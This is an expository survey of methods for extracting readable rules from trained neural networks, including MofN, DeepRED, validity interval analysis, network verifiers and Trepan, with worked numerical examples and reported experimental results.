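Blasig (1994) didn't need initial rules. He added a penalty that pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3, so that each unit can be translated directly into one rule. For example, if a unit has three inputs with weights of 6 and a bias of −9, one true input gives a sum of −3 and two give 3, so the unit means "at least 2 of 3". Since the weighted inputs come in steps of 6 and the bias is an odd multiple of 3, the sum never falls between −3 and 3. Provided that the inputs are themselves close to 0 or 1, the activation is therefore always below 0.05 or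 above 0.95, so the penalty produces the on-off units that the other methods have to assume.

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky compare a unit's weights with a set of templates, each standing for a rule, and pick the closest. Duch's lecture notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describe a cycle of training the network, extracting rules from its weights, putting the rules back into the network and training again. Its inventors called this cycle the connectionist scientist game. The network's architecture is designed to turn one string of symbols into another. Alexander and Mozer later extended the matching to m-of-n rules. They avoided an exponential search by finding the best rule for a unit from a number of templates that grows only with n².

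Setiono and Liu (1995) intervene more often. They train with a penalty that shrinks weights towards 0, and repeatedly prune connections. They then run the training data through the network, group each hidden unit's activations into a few clusters, and replace each activation with its cluster's value. They retrain the network to compensate for this change, and then search for rules over the few remaining connections and possible states. Craven acknowledged that the resulting rule sets were concise, at least for networks with few hidden units, but considered the method too dependent on how the network had been trained.

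Andrews and Geva used hidden units that respond only within a limited range of each input, whereas an ordinary unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary. Each of their units already has the form of a conjunctive rule, such as "x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ lies between 5 and 7", so reading off the rule requires no search. The Łukasiewicz networks of 2026, whose weights can be read as logical formulas, follow the same strategy. Some researchers now train language models with most of their weights held at zero so that people can trace the remaining connections.

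Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, brought order to this variety with a scheme that Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, call the ADT taxonomy. Duch's notes cite the survey and list six respects in which methods differ:

- the kinds of rules they can express
- the quality of those rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency
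- their "translucency", or whether they analyse individual units or the network's overall function
- their computational cost
- whether they need a special training scheme
- how they treat linguistic variables, such as "tall" or "warm"

Unit-by-unit methods all look inside the network, but they are classified differently. Craven calls MofN a local method, while Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* lists it as "eclectic", meaning that it mixes looking inside the network with treating it as a black box. The scheme is more useful for separating translucency, or how far a method looks inside the network, from special training. A method can inspect individual units in a network that had no special training, and the question is how much worse the rules then are.

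### Craven's test of what special training buys

Craven was in a good position to answer this, because he had developed a version of MofN for networks without initial rules. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined MofN with soft weight-sharing, a training method that Nowlan and Hinton had invented to improve accuracy. It adds a penalty for weights that don't lie close to others. The cost to minimise is

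C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

where E is the usual error and λ sets how much it counts. Each pⱼ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is high near its mean μⱼ and falls off at a rate set by its variance σⱼ², and πⱼ is the share of the weights that the curve accounts for. A weight far from every mean has a low probability under the mixture and therefore a high cost. The slope of C shows what happens during training:

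∂C/∂wᵢ = λ ∂E/∂wᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ(wᵢ) (μⱼ − wᵢ)/σⱼ²

Here rⱼ(wᵢ) is the probability that weight i belongs to curve j. The first term moves the weight to reduce the error, and the second pulls it towards the nearby means. For example, a curve with mean 2.5 and variance 0.04 pulls a weight of 2.7 downwards with a strength of 0.2/0.04 = 5, multiplied by r. Training adjusts the means, variances and shares along with the weights, so nobody has to choose the cluster positions beforehand. Craven gave every hidden and output unit five curves of its own, because MofN needs clusters among the weights into each unit.

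He tried this on two problems, recognizing DNA promoters and predicting stress, which had five possible classes, from the NETtalk data. The networks had at most 20 hidden units. On promoters, the networks were 92.1 percent accurate, the MofN rules 88.9 percent and rules from C4.5 86.5 percent. On stress, the figures were 87.0, 83.0 and 79.9 percent. The MofN rules agreed with the networks on 89.3 percent of the promoter test cases and 91.5 percent of the stress test cases.

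Craven then applied MofN to networks trained without soft weight-sharing. The results for stress were:

| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Rules | Conditions in all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| With soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 616.1 |
| Ordinary | 83.1% | 16.0 | 724.5 |

(The thesis also prints 661.9 for the first count of conditions, but its statement that the difference is 108 fits 616.1.)

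Special training made no difference to accuracy but reduced the number of conditions by about 15 percent. On promoters, Craven found the accuracy and comprehensibility of the rules "essentially the same" with and without it. He called the result surprising, and it fits poorly with Towell's report that MofN failed on conventional networks.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Towell complained that the rule sets were not both small and accurate, and 724 conditions in 16 rules is about 45 per rule, too many to take in at a glance. Soft weight-sharing only brought the average down to 35, so it did not make the rules readable either. Another possible reason is that MofN creates the clusters it needs, by averaging the weights whether or not they were close to begin with and then retraining the biases to compensate.

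This is the most direct evidence on the value of special training for a unit-by-unit method, and it favours ordinary training. But the comparison covers only one kind of special training, on two problems with small networks. It also reports accuracy but not fidelity, so the rules from the ordinary networks may have matched those networks less closely. And it is weak evidence about Blasig's method or Andrews and Geva's, which change the units far more than soft weight-sharing does.

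Craven himself decided to move away from individual units. His later program Trepan, which only queries the network, had slightly higher fidelity on both problems and produced far shorter descriptions on the stress problem. He also pointed out that a unit-by-unit rule set may grow with the size of the network even when the network has learned a simple concept.

### Deeper networks

That warning matters more for networks with several hidden layers. According to Zilke, most authors had concentrated on networks with a single hidden layer, and nobody had explicitly tested an extraction method on deep ones. His master's thesis presents DeepRED, an algorithm for extracting rules from deep networks.

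DeepRED extends a method by Sato and Tsukimoto called CRED, which handles one hidden layer. CRED runs the data through the network, records the activations of the hidden units, and grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. The tree contains tests such as "h₂ > 0.5". For each test, CRED grows another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the test comes out true. It then substitutes the rules from these trees into the rules from the first tree. DeepRED uses C4.5 to do the same through any number of layers, from the output back to the inputs, and merges the results into rules about the inputs alone.

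Because DeepRED uses decision trees, it doesn't need on-off units. If the important difference in a unit's activation is between 0.3 and 0.4, a tree can split at 0.35. DeepRED therefore needs no special cost function or starting weights, only data to run through the trained network. Zilke also offers an optional step that prunes inputs before extraction.

One of his test networks solves the XOR problem with eight inputs, in which the answer is "yes" if an odd number of inputs are true. Knowing any single input leaves both answers equally likely, so a program that grows a decision tree directly from the inputs has no basis for choosing which input to split on first. The hidden layers of a deep network can solve the problem in stages, first comparing the inputs in pairs and then comparing the results. If the hidden units encode those comparisons, a layer-by-layer method can recover them.

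Parity also shows how merging can increase the number of rules. Seven pairwise comparisons are enough for eight inputs, and each takes four rules of two conditions, two for "odd" and two for "even", making 28 rules in total. After merging, every rule must mention all eight inputs, because changing any one of them changes the answer, and this takes 128 rules with eight conditions each. For sixteen inputs, the layered description needs 60 rules and the merged one needs 32,768. A person might do better to read the layers separately, but only if the intermediate conditions mean something.

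Errors can also build up. If a conclusion depends on ten intermediate tests, and the rules for each test are right 98 percent of the time with independent errors, all ten are right in about 82 percent of cases.

Zilke compared DeepRED with C4.5 trained directly on the networks' answers, using networks for letter recognition, digit recognition and three artificial problems. DeepRED did better on several of the tasks, but some runs never finished because they needed too much memory or time. He also suggested a more modest use, explaining a single hidden unit in terms of the inputs or an earlier layer, which avoids merging rules for the entire network.

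ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in 2021, was designed to avoid DeepRED's growth in computation. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output directly from that layer's activations, then learns rules that express the conditions in those rules in terms of the inputs. This avoids passing conditions back through every layer in turn. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the data. Like DeepRED, it works on networks after ordinary training, and because the final rules mention only inputs, the hidden units don't have to stand for anything a person could name.

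## Proving that a rule holds for the whole network

DeepRED and ECLAIRE learn their rules from examples run through the network. Such rules can match the network on every example and still be wrong about an input that nobody tried. That may be acceptable in a rough description, but an engineer who wants to know which positions of a robot arm are safe needs a guarantee, because a single exception could damage the arm. Thrun designed validity interval analysis to prove that a rule has no exceptions in a network trained in the ordinary way.

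### Testing a rule with ranges instead of examples

Saito and Nakano, who published one of the earliest extraction methods in 1988, tested each candidate rule on two inputs. For the rule "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃", they set x₁ to 1 and everything else to 0, and checked that the network gave the rule's class. Then they also set x₂ and x₃ to 1 and checked that it no longer did. Suppose the network also requires x₄ to be false. Both tests set x₄ to 0, so neither reveals the missing condition, and the procedure accepts the rule even though it can fail when x₄ is 1.

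Gallant's 1993 test checks a rule by tracking ranges of values through the network. Each input that the rule mentions gets the value the rule requires, and every other input gets its full range, such as 0 to 1. A hidden unit's weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at the low end of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the high end. The sum is largest when these are reversed. The squashing function converts the two sums into the unit's lowest and highest activations, and the test repeats the calculation for the next layer. If the whole output range lies on the correct side of the threshold, the rule is valid.

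This test never accepts an invalid rule. In a network with no hidden layer, it also accepts every valid rule, and it is the same as the worst-case sum used to check the rules for the five-input network. With hidden layers, it can be much too pessimistic and reject valid rules, because it treats each hidden unit as if it could take any value in its range regardless of the others.

Gallant's test can fail to prove a true rule even for a small network. Consider a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute 1/(1 + e^(−(10x − 5))). The network gives class C when the sum h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 exceeds 0. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the sum is always 0.1 and the rule "always C" is true. Each hidden unit ranges from 0.007 (at x = 0) to 0.993 (at x = 1), so the test allows for h₁ = 0.007 together with h₂ = 0.993, which gives a sum of about −0.89. The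 test can't prove the rule because it can't exclude this combination, although no input produces it.

### Assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction

To prove that every input in a region belongs to class C, validity interval analysis assumes that some input in the region does not. Every unit gets a validity interval, a range in which its activation must lie if the assumption is true. The rule sets the intervals of the inputs, the negated conclusion sets the interval of the output, and a unit about which nothing is known gets the interval from 0 to 1. The method then repeatedly shrinks the intervals by removing values that are incompatible with the other intervals. If a unit has no possible values left, the assumption is false and the rule holds without exception.

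The procedure below applies to two neighbouring layers, where the units k in the earlier layer feed the units i in the later one.

1. **Invert the squashing function.** An activation a corresponds to the sum ln(a/(1 − a)), so an interval of activations becomes an interval of sums. For instance, an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 means a sum between 0 and about 2.2. The activations 0 and 1 correspond to minus and plus infinity, so the interval from 0 to 1 puts no limit on the sum.
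2. **Write down the constraints.** With aₖ and bₖ as the ends of an activation interval and a′ᵢ and b′ᵢ as the ends of an interval of sums, these are

   aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for every unit k

   a′ᵢ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + θᵢ ≤ b′ᵢ for every unit i

   where θᵢ is the bias. All of them are linear in the activations xₖ.
3. **Forward phase.** For each unit in the later layer, find the smallest and largest sums that satisfy all the constraints. Convert them to activations and tighten the unit's interval if they lie inside it.
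4. **Backward phase.** For each unit in the earlier layer, find the smallest and largest activations that satisfy all the constraints, and tighten its interval in the same way.

Finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints is a linear programming problem, which Thrun solved with the simplex algorithm. The method goes through all the layers in turn and repeats until no interval changes. It converges because an interval can only shrink or stay the same.

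The method requires only that the network's transfer functions (the squashing functions) be continuous and monotonic, meaning that the activation never falls as the sum rises. This ensures that an interval of activations corresponds to an interval of sums. The logistic function and most others in common use meet this condition. The hidden units don't have to be close to on or off, the weights don't have to form clusters, and the network can be trained in any way.

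In the small network, the negation of "always C" is that h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0, so h₁ must be at least 0.1 below h₂. Since h₂ is at most 0.993, h₁ is at most 0.893. Since h₁ is at least 0.007, h₂ is at least 0.107. The backward phase carries both limits down to the input. An h₁ of at most 0.893 means that x is at most 0.71, and an h₂ of at least 0.107 means that x is at least 0.29. Going forward again, an x between 0.29 and 0.71 puts *both* hidden units between 0.107 and 0.893. One round has trimmed 0.1 from each end of their range, and the following rounds do the same:

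| Rounds completed | Range left for x | Range left for h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.007 to 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.107 to 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.207 to 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.307 to 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.407 to 0.593 |

In the fifth round, h₁ can be at most 0.493, which requires x to be below 0.5, while h₂ must be at least 0.507, which requires x to be above 0.5. No input satisfies both, so the network always gives C.

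A proof takes more work when the output is closer to the threshold. If the constant in the output sum were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the network would still give C for every input, but each round would trim only 0.01 and the contradiction would not appear until the 50th round.

### Finding rules to prove

Validity interval analysis checks proposed rules, so it needs a source of candidates. Thrun described two main ways to search for them.

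A specific-to-general search starts with a single point, such as a training example. The network's answer for that point is already a valid rule, although it covers only that point. The search then slightly widens the allowed range of one feature, checks whether the wider rule is still valid, and keeps the change if it is. If a range grows to cover all of a feature's possible values, that feature drops out of the rule.

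A general-to-specific search first tries to prove "everything is in C" or "nothing is in C". If it can't prove either, it splits the input space into parts and tries again on each part. For the five-input network with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, neither "always 1" nor "always 0" is valid, so the search splits on x₁. When x₁ is false, the sum can't exceed −1, which proves "if not x₁, then 0" and covers half of the 32 inputs. Splitting the other half on x₂, then x₃, and then x₅ where necessary gives six more rules. The seven rules describe the network exactly, but two of the three rules for output 1 have four conditions, while the rules found by hand had only three. The splits produce rules that don't overlap, which can require extra conditions.

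A third source of candidate rules is an ordinary learning program. Someone could train a decision tree on the same data as the network and use validity interval analysis to check which of the tree's rules hold for the network. Thrun suggested this but did not report trying it.

### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used the specific-to-general search on a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a five-jointed robot arm mounted on a table. A network with five hidden units learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip and the angle of its hand from the joint angles. (The paper lists four input units, although the arm has five joints.) Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table, and the rules were meant to separate these unsafe configurations from the safe ones.

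One search started from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. The starting rule had ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each joint. The search removed eight of them and arrived at:

*if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then the arm is safe.*

This rule covers 17.1 percent of all possible configurations. An operator can easily remember it, and it holds whatever the other three joints do. But the proof concerns the network's prediction, not the arm. If the network classifies an unsafe position as safe, a proven rule that covers that position repeats the error. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out the general dilemma that a rule cannot be both faithful to the network and accurate where the network is wrong.

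Thrun generated further rules by picking random configurations and starting a new search whenever no existing rule covered one. The averages were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Rules extracted | Average coverage of one rule | Total coverage | New coverage per added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 0.20 points |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 0.015 points |
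| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 0.0025 points |

According to the text of the paper, about 11 rules cover half of the space, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 47.8 percent for 100 rules. On either figure, the early rules provide most of the coverage. The rules also overlap heavily. Ten thousand rules with an average coverage of 0.335 percent add up to 33.5 times the whole space, so each covered configuration falls under about 40 rules on average. A selection with less overlap could therefore be much shorter, but it would still leave 15.6 percent of the space uncovered.

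### Why the last part is so hard to cover

Each rule describes a box, because it gives every joint its own independent range. Boxes fit poorly against a boundary that runs at an angle. If the safe region is the triangle where x + y is less than 1, inside a square with sides of length 1, the largest box that fits has sides of one half and covers half of the triangle. It leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape, and a box in each covers half of what remains. Seven stages take 127 boxes and leave just under 1 percent of the triangle uncovered, while ten stages take 1,023 boxes and leave about 0.1 percent. Halving the gap therefore roughly doubles the number of boxes. With five joints instead of two dimensions, halving it would take around 16 times as many boxes.

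A single rule with the slanted condition x + y < 1 would cover the triangle completely, and validity interval analysis can prove rules with such conditions. Slanted conditions would also reduce the number of rules for the arm, but they would still leave gaps because its boundary is curved.

The proofs also become harder near the boundary, as the small network with a margin of 0.01 showed. Thrun observed that configurations with the tip close to the table gave very specific rules, while those well inside the safe or unsafe region gave general ones. Some narrow rules may have stopped growing because a wider rule would have been false, and others because the method couldn't prove a true wider rule.

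### True rules that the method can't prove

Validity interval analysis processes one layer of weights at a time and passes only intervals between layers, so it loses information about how units vary together. For example, suppose the small network had four identical hidden units instead of two, with an output sum of h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + 0.1. The sum is still 0.1 for every input, but the assumption that it is at most 0 no longer restricts any single unit. If h₁ takes its highest value, 0.993, then h₂ and h₄ can also be 0.993 while h₃ is 0.007, and the sum is about −0.89. Every other unit can likewise take either end of its range while the sum stays below 0, so no interval shrinks and the method stops in the first round without a proof.

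Splitting the input range solves the problem here. If x is divided into 25 equal pieces, each hidden unit varies by less than 0.1 within any piece, the intervals begin to shrink again, and the method reaches a contradiction in every piece. However, this produces 25 rules where one would be enough. The method's conservative intervals can therefore make rule sets longer than necessary.

Thrun considered replacing linear programming with a nonlinear method that handles several layers at once, which could find more general rules. He warned that an efficient method of this kind might also produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. An optimiser that finds a good solution instead of the best one could miss a counterexample, which would invalidate the proof.

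Another limitation is the amount of computation required. Each sweep through a layer of weights requires two linear programs for every unit on either side of it. The robot-arm network, with 4, 5 and 4 units, needs 36 small programs for its two layers of weights. ALVINN, the driving network with 1,217 inputs and 29 hidden units, needs 2,492 programs for its first layer alone, with up to 1,217 unknowns each. A single proof may need several sweeps, and a search may test thousands of candidates. Thrun reported reasonably fast convergence in all his experiments, including some on larger networks, but acknowledged that a search without knowledge of the problem could take a very long time. Maire also described the process as potentially computation-heavy in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (2000).

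Thrun nevertheless thought the method promising for deep networks, because approximate methods accumulate errors from layer to layer and proven rules do not. The proven rules do stay correct, but the intervals can get looser with every layer, so the rules get narrower as networks get deeper. Few researchers have tested any extraction method on very deep networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, found that most of the methods it covered were for networks with at most three hidden layers.

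### How much of the difficulty is unavoidable

A better algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but not all of them, because checking a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm's result applies to box-shaped rules, to rules with slanted conditions and to m-of-n rules. It also applies to monotonicity rules, such as "raising this input never lowers that output". (Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but validity interval analysis had done so thirty years before.)

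If we fix which ReLU units are on (passing on their sums) and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the rule. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 hidden units.

Finding rules is also hard. Zhou cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from the data. As with co-NP-complete problems, no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

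Checking rules faster does not make them shorter. Parity over eight inputs still takes 128 rules to describe. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate rule set, and faster computers do not resolve that doubt.

Wurm also proved that no finite set of box-shaped, slanted or m-of-n rules can exactly determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless that output is constant. To prove this, Wurm finds a region in which each rule's condition either always holds or never holds, then changes the network slightly inside that region to produce a second network that obeys the same rules but gives different numbers.

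### Exact trees

Any ReLU classifier can be converted into an exact decision tree that tests which units are on or off. The tree first tests whether the sum into the first hidden unit, a weighted sum of the network's inputs, is positive. It then tests the second unit, and so on through the layers. Along any path, the earlier tests have settled which earlier units are on, so the sum into the next unit is also a weighted sum of the network's inputs. The last test compares the output with its threshold.

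For example, take two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and an output of h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. Once the tests that can't change the answer are removed, the tree checks whether x₁ is greater than x₂. If it is, the tree checks whether x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, and if not, whether x₂ − x₁ does. The whole network can therefore be described by one readable rule, which is that it gives "yes" when the two inputs differ by more than 0.5.

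This works because the network has only two hidden units. In general, the number of leaves can double with every unit. When there are few inputs, many branches can be ruled out because no combination of input values satisfies all the tests leading to them. With five inputs and one layer of 50 units, at most 2,369,936 leaves can be reached, out of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But nobody can read a tree with two million leaves, and each test in it uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. Rewriting a network as an equivalent tree therefore doesn't by itself make it understandable.

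*Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* notes that, under weak conditions, a unique smallest set of rules without negations perfectly captures the behavior of a network with yes-or-no inputs. Background knowledge often allows simpler rules that are still perfect. For example, if every patient in a clinic is over 60, a rule can leave out the condition "over 60" without becoming less accurate. However, when background knowledge is used, several different sets of rules may be equally good.

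### From rule proving to network verification

Proving statements about trained networks later grew into a field called neural network verification. Its users mostly want assurance that a network is safe rather than readable rules, but they ask the same basic question Thrun did, whether any input in a given region leads to an output outside a given output region.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also assumes the negation of the property and looks for a contradiction. It extends the simplex algorithm to ReLU units. At first it leaves open whether each unit is on or off, and it corrects values that don't fit the ReLU function. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when the corrections keep failing. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it, whereas validity interval analysis can end with no answer. Katz and colleagues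 tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each.

ReluVal, from 2018, returns to intervals but, where it can, describes each unit by a formula in the inputs, so that quantities that vary together can cancel. Suppose the two hidden units of the small network computed ReLU(10x − 5) instead of the logistic function. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 is then enough to prove the rule. Below 0.5, both units are 0 and the output sum is 0.1. Above 0.5, both are 10x − 5, the two formulas cancel, and the sum is again 0.1. Gallant's plain intervals would need more than 50 pieces to prove the same rule. ReluVal splits the input range whenever its bounds are too loose, much as the general-to-specific search does.

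The leading verifiers of the 2020s combine similar ideas. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. It bounds each output between two linear functions of the inputs, adjusts these functions to tighten the bounds, and splits units into on and off cases if the bounds are still too loose. A graphics processor can work on many of these cases at once. Such tools can prove some properties of image networks with millions of weights, which are far larger than the robot-arm network.

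But the properties are usually much narrower than a useful rule. A typical one is that the label of a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This has the same form as one of Thrun's rules and also starts from a single example. But for a 28-by-28 image in which each pixel may move up or down by 2 steps out of 255, the box of allowed images takes up about 10⁻¹⁴¹⁵ of the space of possible images, whereas the rule for the arm covered 17.1 percent of its space. A proof about such a box is valuable evidence that small disturbances won't change the answer, but it doesn't show which features of an image the network uses.

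Preimage computation comes closer to the original goal. It starts from an output, such as "unsafe", and works backwards to the set of all inputs that produce it. An early version, a rule extraction method from 1999, carries polyhedra (regions with flat faces) backwards through the network. Zhou mentions it among studies that emphasised fidelity or claimed to reach 100 percent. Newer methods use the linear bounds of modern verifiers to approximate the set with regions that either contain it or fit inside it, and they split it into smaller pieces where the fit is poor. Each piece is a rule whose conditions can involve weighted sums of several inputs, so too many pieces again make the result hard for a person to read.

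Other researchers use verifiers to explain single decisions. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer whatever the remaining inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. The usual way to find one is to let the inputs vary freely, one at a time, and use a verifier to check after each whether the answer could now change. If it could, the input goes back to its original value. Otherwise it stays free.

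In the five-input network, suppose that x₁ to x₄ are true and x₅ is false, so the output is 1. Freeing x₁ could change the output, so x₁ stays fixed. Freeing x₂ can't change it, because the sum is still at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. With x₂ free, x₃ and x₅ have to stay fixed, but x₄ can be freed. The explanation is "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅", one of the three rules worked out by hand. Freeing x₅ before x₂ gives "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" instead. Both explanations are correct, so a person who sees only one could easily and wrongly conclude that an input doesn't matter.

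This procedure calls the verifier only once per input, but it doesn't necessarily find the shortest explanation. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) studies a related task for yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest set of a case's true features that still gets a positive answer when all the others are false. It proves that tasks of this kind are NP-hard for multilayer networks, and also for random forests and boosted trees, even though the decision trees these two methods combine are readable individually.

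## Learning a decision tree from the network's answers

Methods that prove rules need the network's weights, and the proofs get harder as the network grows. Running the network on a single input takes comparatively little compute and requires no knowledge of its internals. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree from the network's answers alone. Craven developed the program further in his thesis, where he notes that the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks".

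Craven treated extraction as the problem of learning the network's behavior. A normal learning program has a fixed set of labelled examples, but Trepan can make up any input and use the network's answer as the label, which learning theorists call a membership query. The number of layers, the squashing function and the training procedure don't matter, because Trepan never uses them. Craven even applied it to groups of twenty networks that pool their predictions.

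A tree also gives an answer for every possible input, whereas Thrun's rules for the robot arm did not cover some inputs. But Trepan's tree, like DeepRED's rules, comes with no proof that it matches the network.

### How Trepan grows the tree

1. **Relabel the training data.** Run every training example through the network and replace its label with the network's answer, even where the network is wrong.
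2. **Model the inputs.** Estimate from the training data how often each value of each feature occurs.
3. **Draw queries.** Count the training examples that reach the current node. If there are fewer than a set minimum (10,000 in the thesis), make up the difference with artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to the node, and let the network label them.
4. **Choose a test.** Search for the m-of-n condition that best separates the network's answers.
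5. **Pick the next node.** Expand the one where the tree has most to gain in fidelity.
6. **Stop.** Turn a node into a leaf when nearly all inputs that reach it get the same answer, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

The third step addresses a weakness of direct tree learners such as C4.5. Every split divides the examples, so 303 examples leave fewer than ten per node after five even splits, and the program chooses the tests lowest in the tree on very little evidence. Trepan always has at least 10,000 examples when it chooses a test.

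For a feature with a few possible values, the input model is a table of frequencies. For a continuous feature, Trepan places a narrow bell curve on each of the m training values μⱼ and averages them:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/(σ√(2π))) e^(−(x − μⱼ)²/(2σ²))

The width σ is 1/√m, so the curves get narrower as the amount of data increases. Drawing from this model means picking a training value at random and adding a little noise. Trepan models each feature separately, which later caused problems.

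To draw an input that satisfies an m-of-n test, Trepan first chooses which of the test's conditions to enforce. In Craven's example, inputs at one node must have x₁ above 0.4 and meet at least one of two conditions, "x₁ is below 0.6" and "x₂ is true". Before these restrictions, x₁ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. Once x₁ is limited to values between 0.4 and 1, the first condition has a probability of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Trepan chooses one condition in proportion to these probabilities, so it picks the second with probability 3/5. If it does, it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from anywhere between 0.4 and 1, for example 0.65. This procedure produces inputs that meet both conditions too often, 40 percent of the time instead of the correct 25 percent.

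### One split, worked through

Trepan measures how well a test separates the answers by its information gain. If a share p of the inputs at a node gets the answer 1, the uncertainty there, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty at a node is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. The gain of a test is the uncertainty at the node minus the average uncertainty in the test's two branches, weighted by how many inputs go down each.

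Take the five-input network whose output is 1 when x₁ is true and at least two of {x₂, x₃, not x₅} hold. After the tree tests x₁, the node where x₁ is true covers the 16 combinations of the other four inputs. The network outputs 1 for eight of them, so the uncertainty at that node is 1 bit.

| Test | Answer 1 when the test holds | Answer 1 when it fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 |
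| at least 1 of {x₂, x₃} | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x₂, x₃} | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅} | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

The search starts from the best test on a single feature, here x₂. It then adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and keeps the two best candidates. Adding "not x₅" to either test on x₂ and x₃ can give the test in the last row. A tree that uses this test needs no others, whereas a tree with one feature per test would need five. To avoid fitting chance patterns, Trepan rejects any addition that doesn't significantly change how the test divides the inputs.

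Trepan also never uses a feature in more than one m-of-n test on the same path. Otherwise, finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be NP-hard.

The computation needed to choose a test grows at worst as m²n³v², where m is the number of inputs at the node, n is the number of features and v is the largest number of values a feature can take. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the computation by at most eight, whereas the number of possible conjunctive rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

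### Where to grow and when to stop

To decide which node to expand next, Trepan calculates

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity is measured on those inputs with the node's current label. Suppose 30 percent of inputs reach one node, which is right about the network 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent reach another, which is right 60 percent of the time. The scores are 0.03 and 0.04, so Trepan expands the less visited node.

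A node becomes a leaf when the network gives the same answer for every input in a large enough sample. The settings in the 1996 paper require 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the node's inputs share an answer, and 52 agreeing inputs are enough to meet this requirement. The user sets the limit on the tree's size. Because Trepan adds one node at a time, it produces a series of growing trees and can return the one that best matches the network on held-out examples.

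### Results on six tasks

Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks, each with between 303 and 20,000 examples. He limited each tree to 31 internal nodes, which are the nodes that contain a test. Most of the networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. The task of diagnosing faults in telephone lines instead used groups of twenty networks, and each group had about 10,800 weights and biases. Their starting weights were derived from an expert system's rules to improve accuracy. Craven measured all results on examples that had not been used to train the networks or build the trees.

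Fidelity ranged from 89.1 to 96.8 percent. It was 96.0 percent for heart disease and 91.0 percent for the stress of English words. The other four tasks came out as follows:

| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
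| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Party of US representatives, from votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

(The thesis also prints 97.7 percent for the fidelity on the voting task.)

Craven also ran a program that learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from the data. Trepan's trees were significantly more accurate than both this program's and C4.5's on three of the six tasks, so their advantage there came from learning from the network, not just from the form of the tests. However, Craven had chosen tasks on which networks did better than trees, so Trepan had a better model to learn from.

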